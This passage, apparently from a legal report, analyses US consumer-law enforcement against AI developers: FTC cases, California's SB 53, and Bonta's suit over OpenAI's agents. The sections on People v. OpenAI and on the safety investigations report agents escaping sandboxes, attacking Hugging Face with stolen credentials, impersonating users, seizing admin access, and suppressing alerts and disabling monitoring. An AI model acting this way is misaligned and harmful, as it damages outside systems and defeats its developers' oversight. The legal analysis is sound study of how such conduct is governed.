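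Evolv sold schools AI security scanners that it said would detect weapons and ignore harmless items. The FTC alleged in November 2024 that the scanners missed weapons and flagged laptops. In one school, a scanner failed to detect a seven-inch knife that a student later used in a stabbing. Evolv agreed to stop making unsupported claims and to let certain schools cancel their contracts, but it paid nothing.

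Workado advertised that its tool could identify AI-written text with 98 percent accuracy. In April 2025, the FTC alleged that independent testing had found the tool only 53 percent accurate on general text. Workado settled and had to keep evidence for any future accuracy claims, email its customers about the settlement and file compliance reports for several years.

In each of the three cases, the company had made a specific claim that the FTC could check against test results, or the lack of them, so the FTC did not have to decide how safe a robot lawyer or a weapon scanner ought to be. Rite Aid was harder because the FTC had to identify the precautions a careful company would have taken, with no statute on facial recognition to rely on.

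### How the FTC reversed itself on Rytr

Rytr sells a generative AI writing assistant. One feature produced customer reviews from a few words of input, and some subscribers used it to generate tens of thousands of reviews, according to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*. The FTC charged Rytr in September 2024 as part of Operation AI Comply, a group of cases against five companies, according to Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr*. DoNotPay was another of the five.

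The FTC alleged that Rytr had given its customers the means to deceive the public and that offering its review-generating feature was unfair because the feature had little or no legitimate use. Rytr settled and accepted a ban on selling any service for generating reviews. On December 16, 2024, the outgoing Democratic majority made the order final over the dissents of Republican commissioners Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak.

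A year later, Ferguson was chairman. President Trump had removed the two Democratic commissioners, and the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had told the FTC to review past orders that might burden AI innovation. On December 22, 2025, Ferguson and Mark Meador, the only members of the five-seat commission, set aside the Rytr order. It was the FTC's first action under the plan, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*.

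The two commissioners explained in the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* that Rytr had never violated Section 5. A company can be liable for supplying the means of deception if it writes the misleading material itself, if its product is inherently deceptive, or if it knows or has reason to know that a customer will use the product to break the law. In their view, the 2024 complaint alleged none of these. It did not identify any published fake review. They repeated Ferguson's point that the same theory would condemn makers of pencils, paper and printers.

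They also found that the complaint did not adequately allege injury, and they rejected the claim that the tool had no legitimate use, because an honest customer could edit its output into a real review.

The criticism of the complaint has some force, since Section 45(n) requires an actual or likely injury and a draft that no one posts injures no one. The comparison with pencils is weaker, because few people who buy a pencil use it to write thousands of customer reviews. The FTC could have argued that such volumes gave Rytr reason to know what some of its subscribers were doing. The two commissioners answered that the 2024 complaint had never made that connection.

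Congress allows the FTC to reopen an order when the facts or the law have changed, or when the public interest requires it. The commissioners relied on the public interest, as no new fact about Rytr or new statute had prompted the reversal. Ferguson had already rejected the case on the same legal grounds in 2024, so his disagreement predated the White House plan. The plan gave him an occasion to act on it once his side had the votes.

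An FTC order on AI may last only as long as the majority that approved it, even if its terms run for decades. Rytr had no reason to object to the change to its order, and it consented. Consumers could not appeal because the FTC was the only other party. A federal court injunction is somewhat more durable, since the FTC would have to persuade a judge to change it.

Deception cases look much safer from this kind of reversal than unfairness cases. The commission brought the Workado case under Ferguson, and in the Rytr order it cited the DoNotPay settlement as an example of proper enforcement. The FTC also said it would keep pursuing companies that deceive consumers about what their AI can do. Republicans and Democrats on the commission agree that a company may not lie about its product, but they disagree about how far the FTC should hold a company responsible for what others do with the product.

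### The chatbot study and the 2026 investigation

Like the attorneys general, the FTC can demand information before it accuses anyone. In September 2025 it sent orders about companion chatbots to seven companies: Alphabet, Character.AI's developer, Instagram, its parent Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they tested and monitored the chatbots' effects on children and teenagers, how they made money from engagement, and what they told parents.

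The FTC issued these orders under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without a specific enforcement purpose. Companies must answer or risk daily penalties. The FTC can publish some of what it learns.

The investigation that the FTC confirmed on September 30, 2026, is a more direct threat to the companies. According to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, the FTC told reporters that it was examining Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over risks to consumers, in an inquiry that began in the summer. Anthropic and OpenAI had both reported that their AI agents had escaped test environments and carried out cyberattacks. The FTC normally keeps such investigations secret, but its policies allow disclosure when the public interest warrants it.

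Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, called the investigation the first major US regulatory action since the reports of rogue AI incidents. It came a day after technology executives signed a voluntary AI accord at the White House.

The investigation also covers METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, as Capelouto and Gold (2026) reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*. METR is probably more useful to the FTC as a source of evidence than as a defendant. The FTC Act covers corporations that operate for their own profit or that of their members, so it generally doesn't cover charities, but the FTC can demand documents from many organizations it could not sue.

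On October 14 the FTC sent demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. News reports called them civil subpoenas, but in consumer protection cases the FTC uses civil investigative demands, which can also require written answers. Each was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). Curi's source said that demands to third-party AI organizations would follow.

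CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported that an FTC spokesperson had confirmed the demands sent to the two companies. OpenAI told Axios in a statement that it would "engage constructively with the FTC", according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026).

On October 26, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, the same day the company began pitching its stock market listing to investors (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic had warned investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny. The evidence of disproportionate scrutiny is mixed, because a spokesperson said that individuals at other AI companies had also received demands, without naming them.

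The FTC does not appear to have filed a case against either company by early December. The documents it requested suggest two possible legal theories. Marketing materials would help it show that a company had misled customers about safety, as in the DoNotPay case. Records of incidents and safeguards would help it show that a company had failed to take reasonable precautions, as in the Rite Aid case.

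An unfairness claim would fit the hacking incidents better than a deception claim, because the people an AI agent harms may never have seen the developer's advertisements. The shoppers in the Rite Aid case were not customers of the facial recognition system either. But the FTC would need evidence of injury to consumers, and the best-known target so far, Hugging Face, is a company.

The FTC would also need to write a precise order. In *LabMD*, the appeals court threw out an order that required "reasonable" data security without defining it, because the order was too vague for a court to enforce. An order to maintain reasonable safeguards against rogue agents would be open to the same objection. The FTC could avoid the problem by specifying which tests a developer must run and what access its agents may have during them.

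The investigation can influence the companies even if the FTC never brings a case. Anthropic told investors that it could lead to significant costs and changes in the design of its models. Enforcement can evidently loosen and then tighten within a year under the same chairman. Ferguson set aside the Rytr order because it burdened AI innovation, but he has since taken the view that companies should not release unsafe AI systems. He also co-chairs the president's Super Intelligence Force, which in October ordered AI companies to report and fix incidents immediately.

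### Private lawsuits that rely on Section 5

Consumers cannot sue under Section 5. In the leading case, *Holloway v. Bristol-Myers Corporation* (1973), buyers of the painkiller Excedrin sued over its advertising. The federal appeals court in Washington, DC, held that Congress had left enforcement to the FTC, which can choose its cases and develop a consistent policy. The court reasoned that private suits would disrupt this arrangement because plaintiffs have no duty to consider the wider public interest. The federal appeals court for the western states reached the same result that year in a suit against Coca-Cola.

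Private plaintiffs in California therefore plead a breach of Section 5 as an unlawful practice under the UCL, and courts have often accepted this. In *Rubenstein v. Neiman Marcus* (2017), a shopper alleged that price tags in a discount store compared its prices with ones the retailer's regular stores had never charged. She relied partly on the FTC's guides to deceptive pricing, which give private people no right to sue. The federal appeals court for the western states let her case proceed, reasoning that almost any law can support a UCL claim. The decision is unpublished, so it does not bind other judges.

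Defendants respond that this undoes *Holloway* by letting plaintiffs get through the UCL what Congress denied them. The bank customers' victory in *Rose* makes that argument difficult in California state courts, because Congress has never expressly barred state suits that rely on Section 5. Section 19 of the FTC Act also preserves other state-law remedies, much like the clause that helped those customers.

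Outside California, judges have disagreed about a similar tactic in data breach cases, in which plaintiffs argue that a company was negligent because it violated Section 5. A federal judge in Georgia accepted the argument against the credit bureau Equifax in 2019. A federal judge in Ohio rejected it in 2020 in a case against the restaurant chain Sonic, reasoning that Section 5 contains no specific standard of conduct. The broad wording that lets the FTC apply Section 5 to new technology also makes it hard for others to derive precise duties from it.

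A UCL plaintiff may gain less from Section 5 than she expects, because the UCL already bans unfair and fraudulent practices. The main advantage of Section 5 is the clear definition of unfairness in section 45(n), since California's courts have not settled on one for consumer cases. But under that definition she must prove substantial injury and show that benefits do not outweigh it, and some of California's own tests are easier to meet.

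A plaintiff suing under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) is not bound by the FTC's changes in position. If a restaurant lost customers to fake reviews from a tool like Rytr's, it could still argue in a California court that selling the tool violated Section 5. The judge would not have to follow the FTC's 2025 order, though the order's legal analysis would be the defendant's strongest support.

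## When a developer's own safety promises become the rule

No statute requires Larkmoor to let outsiders test its chatbot. But if the company announces that an independent laboratory tests every new model, and then releases one that no laboratory has tested, an enforcer can sue it for deception without showing that it broke another law. This approach suits AI well because the largest developers' own safety rules are more detailed than any that American legislatures have written for them.

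### From a published promise to a deceptive practice

The FTC developed this kind of case around privacy promises. In 2001 the drug company Eli Lilly ran an email reminder service for people taking the antidepressant Prozac and promised to protect their privacy. An employee sent a message that showed all 669 subscribers one another's email addresses. No statute had obliged Lilly to make the promise, but the FTC charged the company with deception because it had not taken the steps needed to keep it, such as training the employee properly. Lilly settled in 2002 and agreed to set up a security program.

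Safety frameworks are harder to enforce this way, partly because many of their promises concern the future. A developer that promises to delay a dangerous model and later changes its mind may have meant the promise when it made it. Statements about current practice, such as "We monitor our agents around the clock," are easier to enforce because they are either true or false when the company publishes them.

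The statement also has to be specific enough for a court to check. "Safety is at the heart of everything we do" is puffery, while "An outside laboratory has thirty days with every model before release" is a factual claim that an enforcer could disprove using the company's calendar. Much of a typical framework falls between the two because the developer reserves some judgment for itself, for example by promising "appropriate" safeguards for models it considers high-risk. The promise was false if the developer applied no safeguards to those models, but if it applied weak ones, an enforcer would have to argue about what was appropriate.

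A developer could also argue that its framework only describes goals. In 2017 the federal appeals court for the western states rejected a suit by Hewlett-Packard shareholders over the chief executive's violations of an ethics code he had publicly promoted. The court treated the code as aspirational, so his conduct did not make it a false statement. Although that was a securities case, defendants in consumer protection cases can use the same reasoning. The argument is weaker when a framework sets a threshold and names the safeguard that applies once it is reached.

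Few subscribers open a safety framework, so a private plaintiff may struggle to show that it influenced her. This is less of a problem for California's attorney general, who only has to show that a statement was likely to deceive. Developers also repeat the main points of their frameworks in launch announcements and interviews, which reach many more people.

Materiality may be the most difficult element to prove. The FTC presumes that safety claims matter to buyers, but the obvious examples concern the buyer's own safety. A promise to stop a model from helping someone build a biological weapon mainly protects strangers, and a student who wants help with homework might subscribe without it. A hospital that gives an AI agent access to its records has a more direct interest in whether the developer checked the agent for deceptive behavior. An enforcer would therefore be better off building its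 case around business customers.

### What SB 53 adds to a promise

California's SB 53 removes most of these difficulties for large frontier developers. The State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires them to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, what it does about such a model, how it uses outside assessors, and how it manages models it runs only internally.

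When a large developer releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. An enforcer can then compare the framework with the developer's account of following it.

The act also bars all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. It bars large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their frameworks as well. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

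A statement does not violate the ban if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. This exception does not cover the duty to follow the framework. A developer that breaks its own framework because it honestly misread it may not have violated the ban, but it has still violated that duty.

| | Deception under a general statute | SB 53's ban on false statements | SB 53's duty to follow the framework |
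|---|---|---|---|
| Does the enforcer need a misleading statement? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Must the statement matter to buyers? | Yes | No | No |
| Does good faith excuse the developer? | Generally not | Yes, if the statement was also reasonable | No |
| What subjects does it cover? | Anything that affects a purchase or use | Catastrophic risk and compliance with the framework | Whatever the framework promises about catastrophic risk |

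The act lets developers change their promises. After a material change, a large developer has 30 days to publish the new framework and a justification. Larkmoor could arguably drop its rule on outside testing one day, release a model without that testing the next, and publish the new framework and its justification three weeks later. The attorney general could reply that the published version binds the company until a new one replaces it. The act does not settle which reading is right.

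### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A possible test of these duties came within six weeks of the act taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Altman said it was the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity risk in the Preparedness Framework, the company's published safety framework. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI made the model available to paying ChatGPT users but did not immediately let customers automate it at scale, and that it limited high-risk security work to vetted professionals.

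Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. The framework requires special safeguards to prevent models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving their developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

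OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It reads the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when a model combines high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the safety report it released with the model. It also acknowledged that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on proxy tests.

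Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. Encode was a sponsor of SB 53, according to the California State Assembly analysis of the bill, so it had an interest in a strict reading. The Midas Project added that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks of autonomous work, and argued that OpenAI should have resolved any ambiguity before the release.

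The objection about timing is strong. OpenAI can use a safety report to explain how it reads its framework, but not to change what the framework required when the company released the model. If the new reading was a material change, SB 53 required OpenAI to publish a modified framework with a justification, and a passage in another document would hardly be enough. If the new reading only clarified the framework, a court would have to decide what the original text meant. Judges often read an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, though they might hesitate to read a framework that way when the result is a penalty.

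The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. It does not appear to have announced a finding, penalty or lawsuit over GPT-5.3-Codex by early December 2026, so the accusation remains unresolved. A similar question arose in July, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Some experts doubted whether the company had properly implemented its framework's safeguards for large-scale internal use of its models (Fortune, 2026).

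### People v. OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company's for-profit arm, in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026. He relied on what OpenAI had told the public about its testing.

That July, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models in a sandbox that should have kept them off the internet. About 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face that lasted roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. KQED reported that Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions and concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a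 cybersecurity test. The agents gained access to five customer datasets.

The California Attorney General's complaint accuses OpenAI of deliberately leaving out or removing its usual safeguards while training and experimenting with models. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped the sandbox. By its own account, OpenAI learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later.

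In the deception claim, Bonta compares this record with OpenAI's assurances. He alleges that the company repeatedly told the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in sandboxes strong enough to contain them, but that it "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and pressed ahead despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. The alleged breaches of internal policy help to show that the public assurances were false, although breaking a policy the public has never seen does not by itself deceive anyone.

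The fifteen states that wrote to OpenAI in August had already made the same comparison. Their letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), faulted the company for not checking whether its supposedly "secure and isolated" test system really was. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the states said OpenAI might have violated consumer protection laws and demanded that it stop the testing until it could show the work was safe.

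Bonta also describes the Hugging Face incident as one of many. OpenAI's agents allegedly attacked software code databases, informational websites and foreign government databases containing health information. They also compromised the company's own systems and obtained administrator-level access. According to Xinhua, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The difference could support a claim of deception by omission if OpenAI gave the impression that its public list was complete.

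Bonta's office served a subpoena on September 30. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to provide details of all the incidents.

### The counts and the missing SB 53 claim

According to *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the count under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) has three parts. The first is that OpenAI created a public nuisance. The second is that it committed fraud, both in its safety statements and through its agents' use of impersonation and stolen or falsified credentials. The third is that it was unfair to develop such capable models without safeguards to match the risk. A separate count seeks a court order to end the nuisance directly.

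Neither this summary nor the complaint's caption mentions SB 53. Bonta borrows the Civil Code's definition of public nuisance, which covers obstruction of the free use of property when it affects a community or a considerable number of people. Public officials can already sue to stop a nuisance, so this is not borrowed enforcement in the usual sense. Pleading the same facts under the UCL lets Bonta also seek a civil penalty.

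The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites a Politico report that the Hugging Face attack fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules. This is plausible for the duty to report incidents, since most of the act's incident categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The one exception covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, but it excludes evaluations designed to provoke that behavior.

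The report is less convincing about enforcement. The duty to follow a framework applies whether or not anyone is hurt. If OpenAI's framework promised safeguards for models under internal testing and the company left them out, Bonta could seek the act's penalty. He may have wanted to avoid another argument about what the framework means, and a claim about secure sandboxes does not require one. He could also ask the court for permission to add an SB 53 claim later.

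The most unusual part of the case is the theory that the agents' own deceptions count as OpenAI's fraud. The UCL's fraudulent prong covers practices likely to deceive the public, but an agent that uses a stolen password deceives a login system. If the court accepts the theory anyway, a developer could be liable under consumer law for what its agents tell strangers, even if the developer never made a promise about those agents.

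Vinyas compared the case with suits by Florida, Texas and the eight states that sued in October. Those states mostly use the incidents to show that OpenAI misled ChatGPT users, while California treats the owners of the attacked systems and the wider public as the victims. California's approach fits nuisance law well but restitution poorly, because Hugging Face lost no money to OpenAI that a court could order OpenAI to return. Customers who paid for OpenAI's products after reading its assurances would have a better claim to restitution.

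Bonta wants an injunction, an order to end the nuisance, restitution, legal fees and any profits OpenAI made from the alleged violations. He also seeks $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. If the court counted each loss of control as one violation, 80 incidents would lead to $400,000 in penalties (80 × 2 × $2,500). The deception claim could produce a much larger sum, because California courts have counted violations by the number of people who heard a misleading pitch.

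The injunction would probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalties, but Vinyas found California's request for it somewhat underspecified. Some other states have asked for precise orders, including a halt to developing or evaluating new models until outsiders verify the safeguards. California will eventually need similar detail, or its order could be too vague to enforce, as the FTC's was in *LabMD*.

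*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that OpenAI said California seemed to be singling it out for a problem that all the major AI labs had found. OpenAI pointed to its published technical report, an independent report it had commissioned, its notices to affected organizations, and its new framework for disclosing misalignment, meaning behavior by its models that departs from its instructions or goals. It said it would continue to work constructively with the attorney general's office.

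Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI, according to The Next Web. This helps OpenAI argue, against the unfairness and nuisance claims, that even a careful company could have lost control of its agents. It does not help much against the deception claim, which depends on what OpenAI told the public. Other developers may face less liability if they had the same problem but promised less.

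### Whether punishing broken promises leads to fewer promises

Companies can avoid this kind of liability by saying less, which also leaves less evidence to use against them. Some of Bonta's evidence comes from OpenAI's own publications, including its October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. He also cites its later research, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

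A second UCL suit uses AI companies' general warnings as evidence against them. On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably end the world and the estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a 25 percent chance that things go very badly. The plaintiffs agree with these warnings and argue that they show the companies know how dangerous their products are.

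Liability for broken promises can also make companies more careful. Suppose a developer, Larkmoor, earns $3 million a year from business customers because it promises thirty days of outside testing. Each year there is a 20 percent chance that competition will lead it to release early, which would cost $20 million in penalties and legal fees. The expected cost is $4 million a year, so Larkmoor would do better to withdraw the promise. But if spending $500,000 a year on better planning cut the chance of a breach to 5 percent, the expected cost, including planning, would fall to $1.5 million, and Larkmoor would do better to invest in planning and keep the promise.

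On these assumptions, liability makes developers keep the promises that are cheap to honor and drop the expensive ones. The expensive promises may matter most for safety, because developers are most likely to cut corners when caution is expensive.

SB 53 limits this effect by requiring large developers to publish a framework. A developer cannot avoid liability by staying silent, and if its framework is too vague to address the ten required subjects, the attorney general can argue that the framework does not comply. The developer must also publicly justify material changes, so journalists, customers and employees can see when it weakens a promise.

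The act sets no minimum level of safety. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described its requirement as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. A developer can comply by clearly describing modest precautions. The ban on false statements may also make executives more guarded in interviews, where the act does not require them to discuss catastrophic risk, though the good-faith exception should reassure those who give honest opinions.

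Investors also expect disclosure. According to the nonprofits' complaint, Anthropic stated in its November 2026 filing for a stock market listing that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for the entire insurance industry to cover. A company that hid a risk of that size from investors could face claims under securities law.

A company can more easily keep a costly safety promise when the law binds its competitors too. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. It had opposed an earlier version of the law. Fortune (2026) quoted an expert who thought the request might also help OpenAI hold its lead by creating an obstacle for competitors. OpenAI could have that motive and still care about safety, since a company that has to pay for strong precautions has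 good reason to want its rivals to pay for them too.

Regulators can also obtain promises in exchange for something the company wants. When OpenAI restructured as a public benefit corporation, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured 20 concessions from it, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). One requires the new corporation's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission in decisions about safety and security. OpenAI cannot drop such a commitment just by editing a web page, and the attorneys general do not need to find a customer who relied on it.

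Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitments to pause development shows how hard it is to identify the effect of liability. Fear of liability could explain the timing, since SB 53 had made large developers' safety frameworks binding only weeks earlier. Competition explains the decision at least as well, because a company that pauses alone loses ground to its rivals and so has a strong reason to drop the commitment even if nobody can sue over it. Anthropic had also supported SB 53, which would be odd for a company trying to avoid legal consequences for its framework.

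Openly withdrawing a promise is not deception, whatever the motive. An enforcer would have a case only if Anthropic had broken the commitment while it was in force or kept advertising it to customers after withdrawing it.

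## What private plaintiffs must prove and what they can win

A subscriber who sues an AI developer under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) must prove that she personally suffered a loss, which the state's attorney general does not have to do. Even if she proves it, she may win only a few dollars.

### Lost money or property

The corporation in *Stop Youth Addiction* could not bring its case today. Proposition 64, which California voters passed in November 2004, limits private UCL suits to people who have "lost money or property as a result of the unfair competition". A plaintiff must meet this standing requirement before a court will hear her claim.

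In *Kwikset Corp. v. Superior Court* (2011), the California Supreme Court held that buyers have lost enough to sue if they relied on a false label and would not have bought the product without it. Kwikset had sold locksets labeled "Made in U.S.A.", although some contained foreign parts. The Court of Appeal had ruled against the buyers because the locks worked, so they had received what they paid for. The Supreme Court reasoned that buyers may care how a product is made, whatever its other qualities, and gave kosher food as an example.

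The loss can be tiny, and it can consist of paying too much, receiving too little, or having to make an otherwise unnecessary purchase. The court also held that a plaintiff can have standing to seek an injunction even if she has no right to restitution.

The plaintiff must also show that the company's conduct caused her loss. If her claim concerns a false statement, she must show that she relied on it, as the court held in *In re Tobacco II Cases* (2009). The statement need not be her only reason for buying, and a smoker who saw years of cigarette advertising does not have to identify which advertisement persuaded him.

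### A subscriber sues over a missing disclosure

Suppose Larkmoor, which has a million California subscribers paying $20 a month, has posted nothing about its training data since AB 2013 took effect in January 2026. At the end of the year a subscriber, Nora, sues under the unlawful prong. The breach is obvious, and she has paid Larkmoor $240. But she had a working chatbot for twelve months, so she has to explain what she lost.

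Larkmoor would cite *Peterson v. Cellco Partnership* (2008), in which customers bought mobile phone insurance from an unlicensed seller. They lost because they received the insurance and did not allege that a licensed seller would have charged less. Nora therefore has to allege that the missing disclosure changed what she bought or what she paid. She could say she would have chosen another chatbot, or that Larkmoor could not have charged $20 if subscribers had known what was in its training data.

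When a claim is based on an omission, California courts generally ask whether the plaintiff would have noticed the information and acted differently. Nora would have to persuade a judge that she would have read a page about datasets before paying. A photographer who avoids companies that train on copyrighted pictures could say this credibly, but someone who subscribed for help with recipes would struggle. Joining in 2025, before the duty began, would not matter much, because Nora paid again every month.

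The history of AB 2013 helps the plaintiff somewhat. *Scouting the battlefield* (Haas, 2025) found that one of the legislature's aims was to help consumers choose intelligently between models, which suggests that lawmakers thought the information would matter to buyers. The *Kwikset* court drew a similar conclusion from the state's specific ban on false claims of American origin.

Nora's worst problem is that she does not know what the missing summary would have said. If Larkmoor had trained its chatbot on licensed books and public records, an honest summary would have driven nobody away and the price would have stayed at $20. If it had used stolen medical files, many subscribers might have left. Only Larkmoor knows which is true, and Nora has to write her complaint without seeing its records. She can argue that a company with nothing embarrassing to disclose would probably have obeyed the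 law, but some companies break it through carelessness.

### Money back but no damages

The rule against damages comes from *Korea Supply Co. v. Lockheed Martin Corp.* (2003), a dispute over military radar. Korea Supply Company stood to earn a commission of more than $30 million if South Korea bought a Canadian manufacturer's system. It alleged that a competitor won the contract with bribes and sexual favors. The California Supreme Court held that the company could not recover the competitor's profits under the UCL. Korea Supply had only hoped for a commission and had never owned the money, so awarding it would have amounted to damages. The court let the company pursue a separate claim for interference with its business.

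Courts usually measure a deceived buyer's restitution as the price she paid minus the value of what she received. The table shows this calculation for a year of Larkmoor subscriptions.

| Part of the price that Larkmoor could not have charged with an honest disclosure | Restitution for one subscriber | Restitution for a million subscribers |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 |
| 1 percent, or 20 cents a month | $2.40 | $2.4 million |
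| 5 percent, or $1 a month | $12 | $12 million |
| All of it, or $20 a month | $240 | $240 million |

A full refund would be hard to justify, because it assumes that the chatbot was worth nothing to people who kept using it. Nora's lawyers would more likely seek a small price premium. They might hire an economist to run a conjoint survey, in which people choose between subscriptions with different prices and features, and the economist estimates from their choices what each feature is worth. Larkmoor would reply that people give training data more weight in a survey that lists it than they do when they pay for a chatbot. It would also argue that a survey of buyers cannot show what price a seller would have accepted.

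A class can prove deception and still recover no money. In 2015 a California appeals court upheld a judgment against smokers who had sued over Marlboro Lights. The trial judge had found the marketing was likely to deceive them into thinking the cigarettes were less harmful. But the smokers had not proved how much less the cigarettes were worth than the price they paid, so the judge ordered no restitution.

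Someone who was harmed without paying the company is in an even worse position. If the patient with the $9,000 hospital bill used the free version of the chatbot, Larkmoor has none of her money to return, because the $9,000 went to the hospital. But she did lose money because of the advice, so she might have standing under *Kwikset* to seek an injunction.

Free users sometimes argue that they paid with their personal data. Federal judges in California have accepted this as a loss of property in some privacy cases and rejected it in others. A judge who accepted it would still need a way to price one person's chatbot conversations.

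### How federal court changes the claim

Larkmoor would probably try to move a class action worth more than $5 million to federal court, where Nora would have to meet two more requirements.

Under the Constitution, a plaintiff needs a concrete injury to sue in federal court. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the credit bureau TransUnion had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers, and had sent reports on 1,853 of them to businesses. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the other 6,332 could not recover damages over the false alerts because no one outside the company had seen them. Most of the class also lost a claim that TransUnion had sent them their own files in a form that broke the law, because there was no evidence that anyone except Ramirez had opened the mailings.

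A subscriber who would never have looked at Larkmoor's disclosure is like the people with the unopened mail. A subscriber who paid a higher price has a concrete injury, so the price premium argument matters in federal court as well. Larkmoor might still hesitate to argue that plaintiffs lack standing, because a federal court that agrees normally has to send a removed case back to state court, where the UCL's own test applies.

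In *Sonner v. Premier Nutrition Corp.* (2020), the federal appeals court for the western states held that a federal judge cannot order restitution under the UCL if damages would be an adequate remedy, even when a state judge could. Kathleen Sonner had led a class action over Joint Juice, a drink that its maker advertised as good for the joints. Shortly before trial, she dropped her claim for damages, which a jury would have decided, and asked the judge for $32 million in restitution instead.

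The *Sonner* rule hurts plaintiffs in false advertising cases most, because they can usually claim damages under another California statute, the Consumers Legal Remedies Act, which bans a list of deceptive sales practices. Nora may fare better because AB 2013 provides no damages, so she can argue that restitution is her only remedy.

### From one subscriber to a class

Since Proposition 64, a plaintiff who wants restitution for other people has to bring a class action. A state judge will ask whether the group is identifiable, whether its members' shared questions outweigh their individual ones, and whether the named plaintiff is typical of the group.

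*Tobacco II* makes this easier, because only the named plaintiff has to prove reliance. Larkmoor's breach was also identical for everyone, since there was no summary for any subscriber to see. The company would argue that most subscribers did not care. Nora's best reply is that the missing disclosure raised the market price, so even indifferent subscribers paid the extra dollar. If she cannot prove that the price rose generally, the class will probably fail.

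Federal judges are stricter about who belongs in a class. In *Mazza v. American Honda* (2012), the appeals court rejected a class of car buyers partly because many of them had probably never seen the advertisements for the braking system at issue. Customers suing over a safety framework that few of them had read would face the same difficulty.

Tesla's case shows how a company's way of selling can help plaintiffs show that buyers saw its claims. Owners sued in 2022 over claims about its driver-assistance software, including that its cars had all the hardware needed for full self-driving. Tesla sells directly to customers and does little conventional advertising. In August 2025 a federal judge in San Francisco certified a class action by California buyers of the software, reasoning that thousands of them had probably seen the claims on Tesla's website and in its other communications. AI developers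 also sell mostly through their own websites, so plaintiffs could use this reasoning for claims on a sign-up page.

The proposed class action over Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, involves a claim that is easier to value in dollars than claims about training data or safety. According to Law360's *Anthropic Lied About Pricier Plans, Claude Max Users Say*, customers sued in June 2026, alleging that subscriptions marketed as giving five or twenty times the usage of a cheaper plan gave far less. In November a federal magistrate judge narrowed the case but let it continue because the advertising was "plausibly misleading", as Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates* reported. The ruling means only that the allegations are sufficient for the case to proceed.

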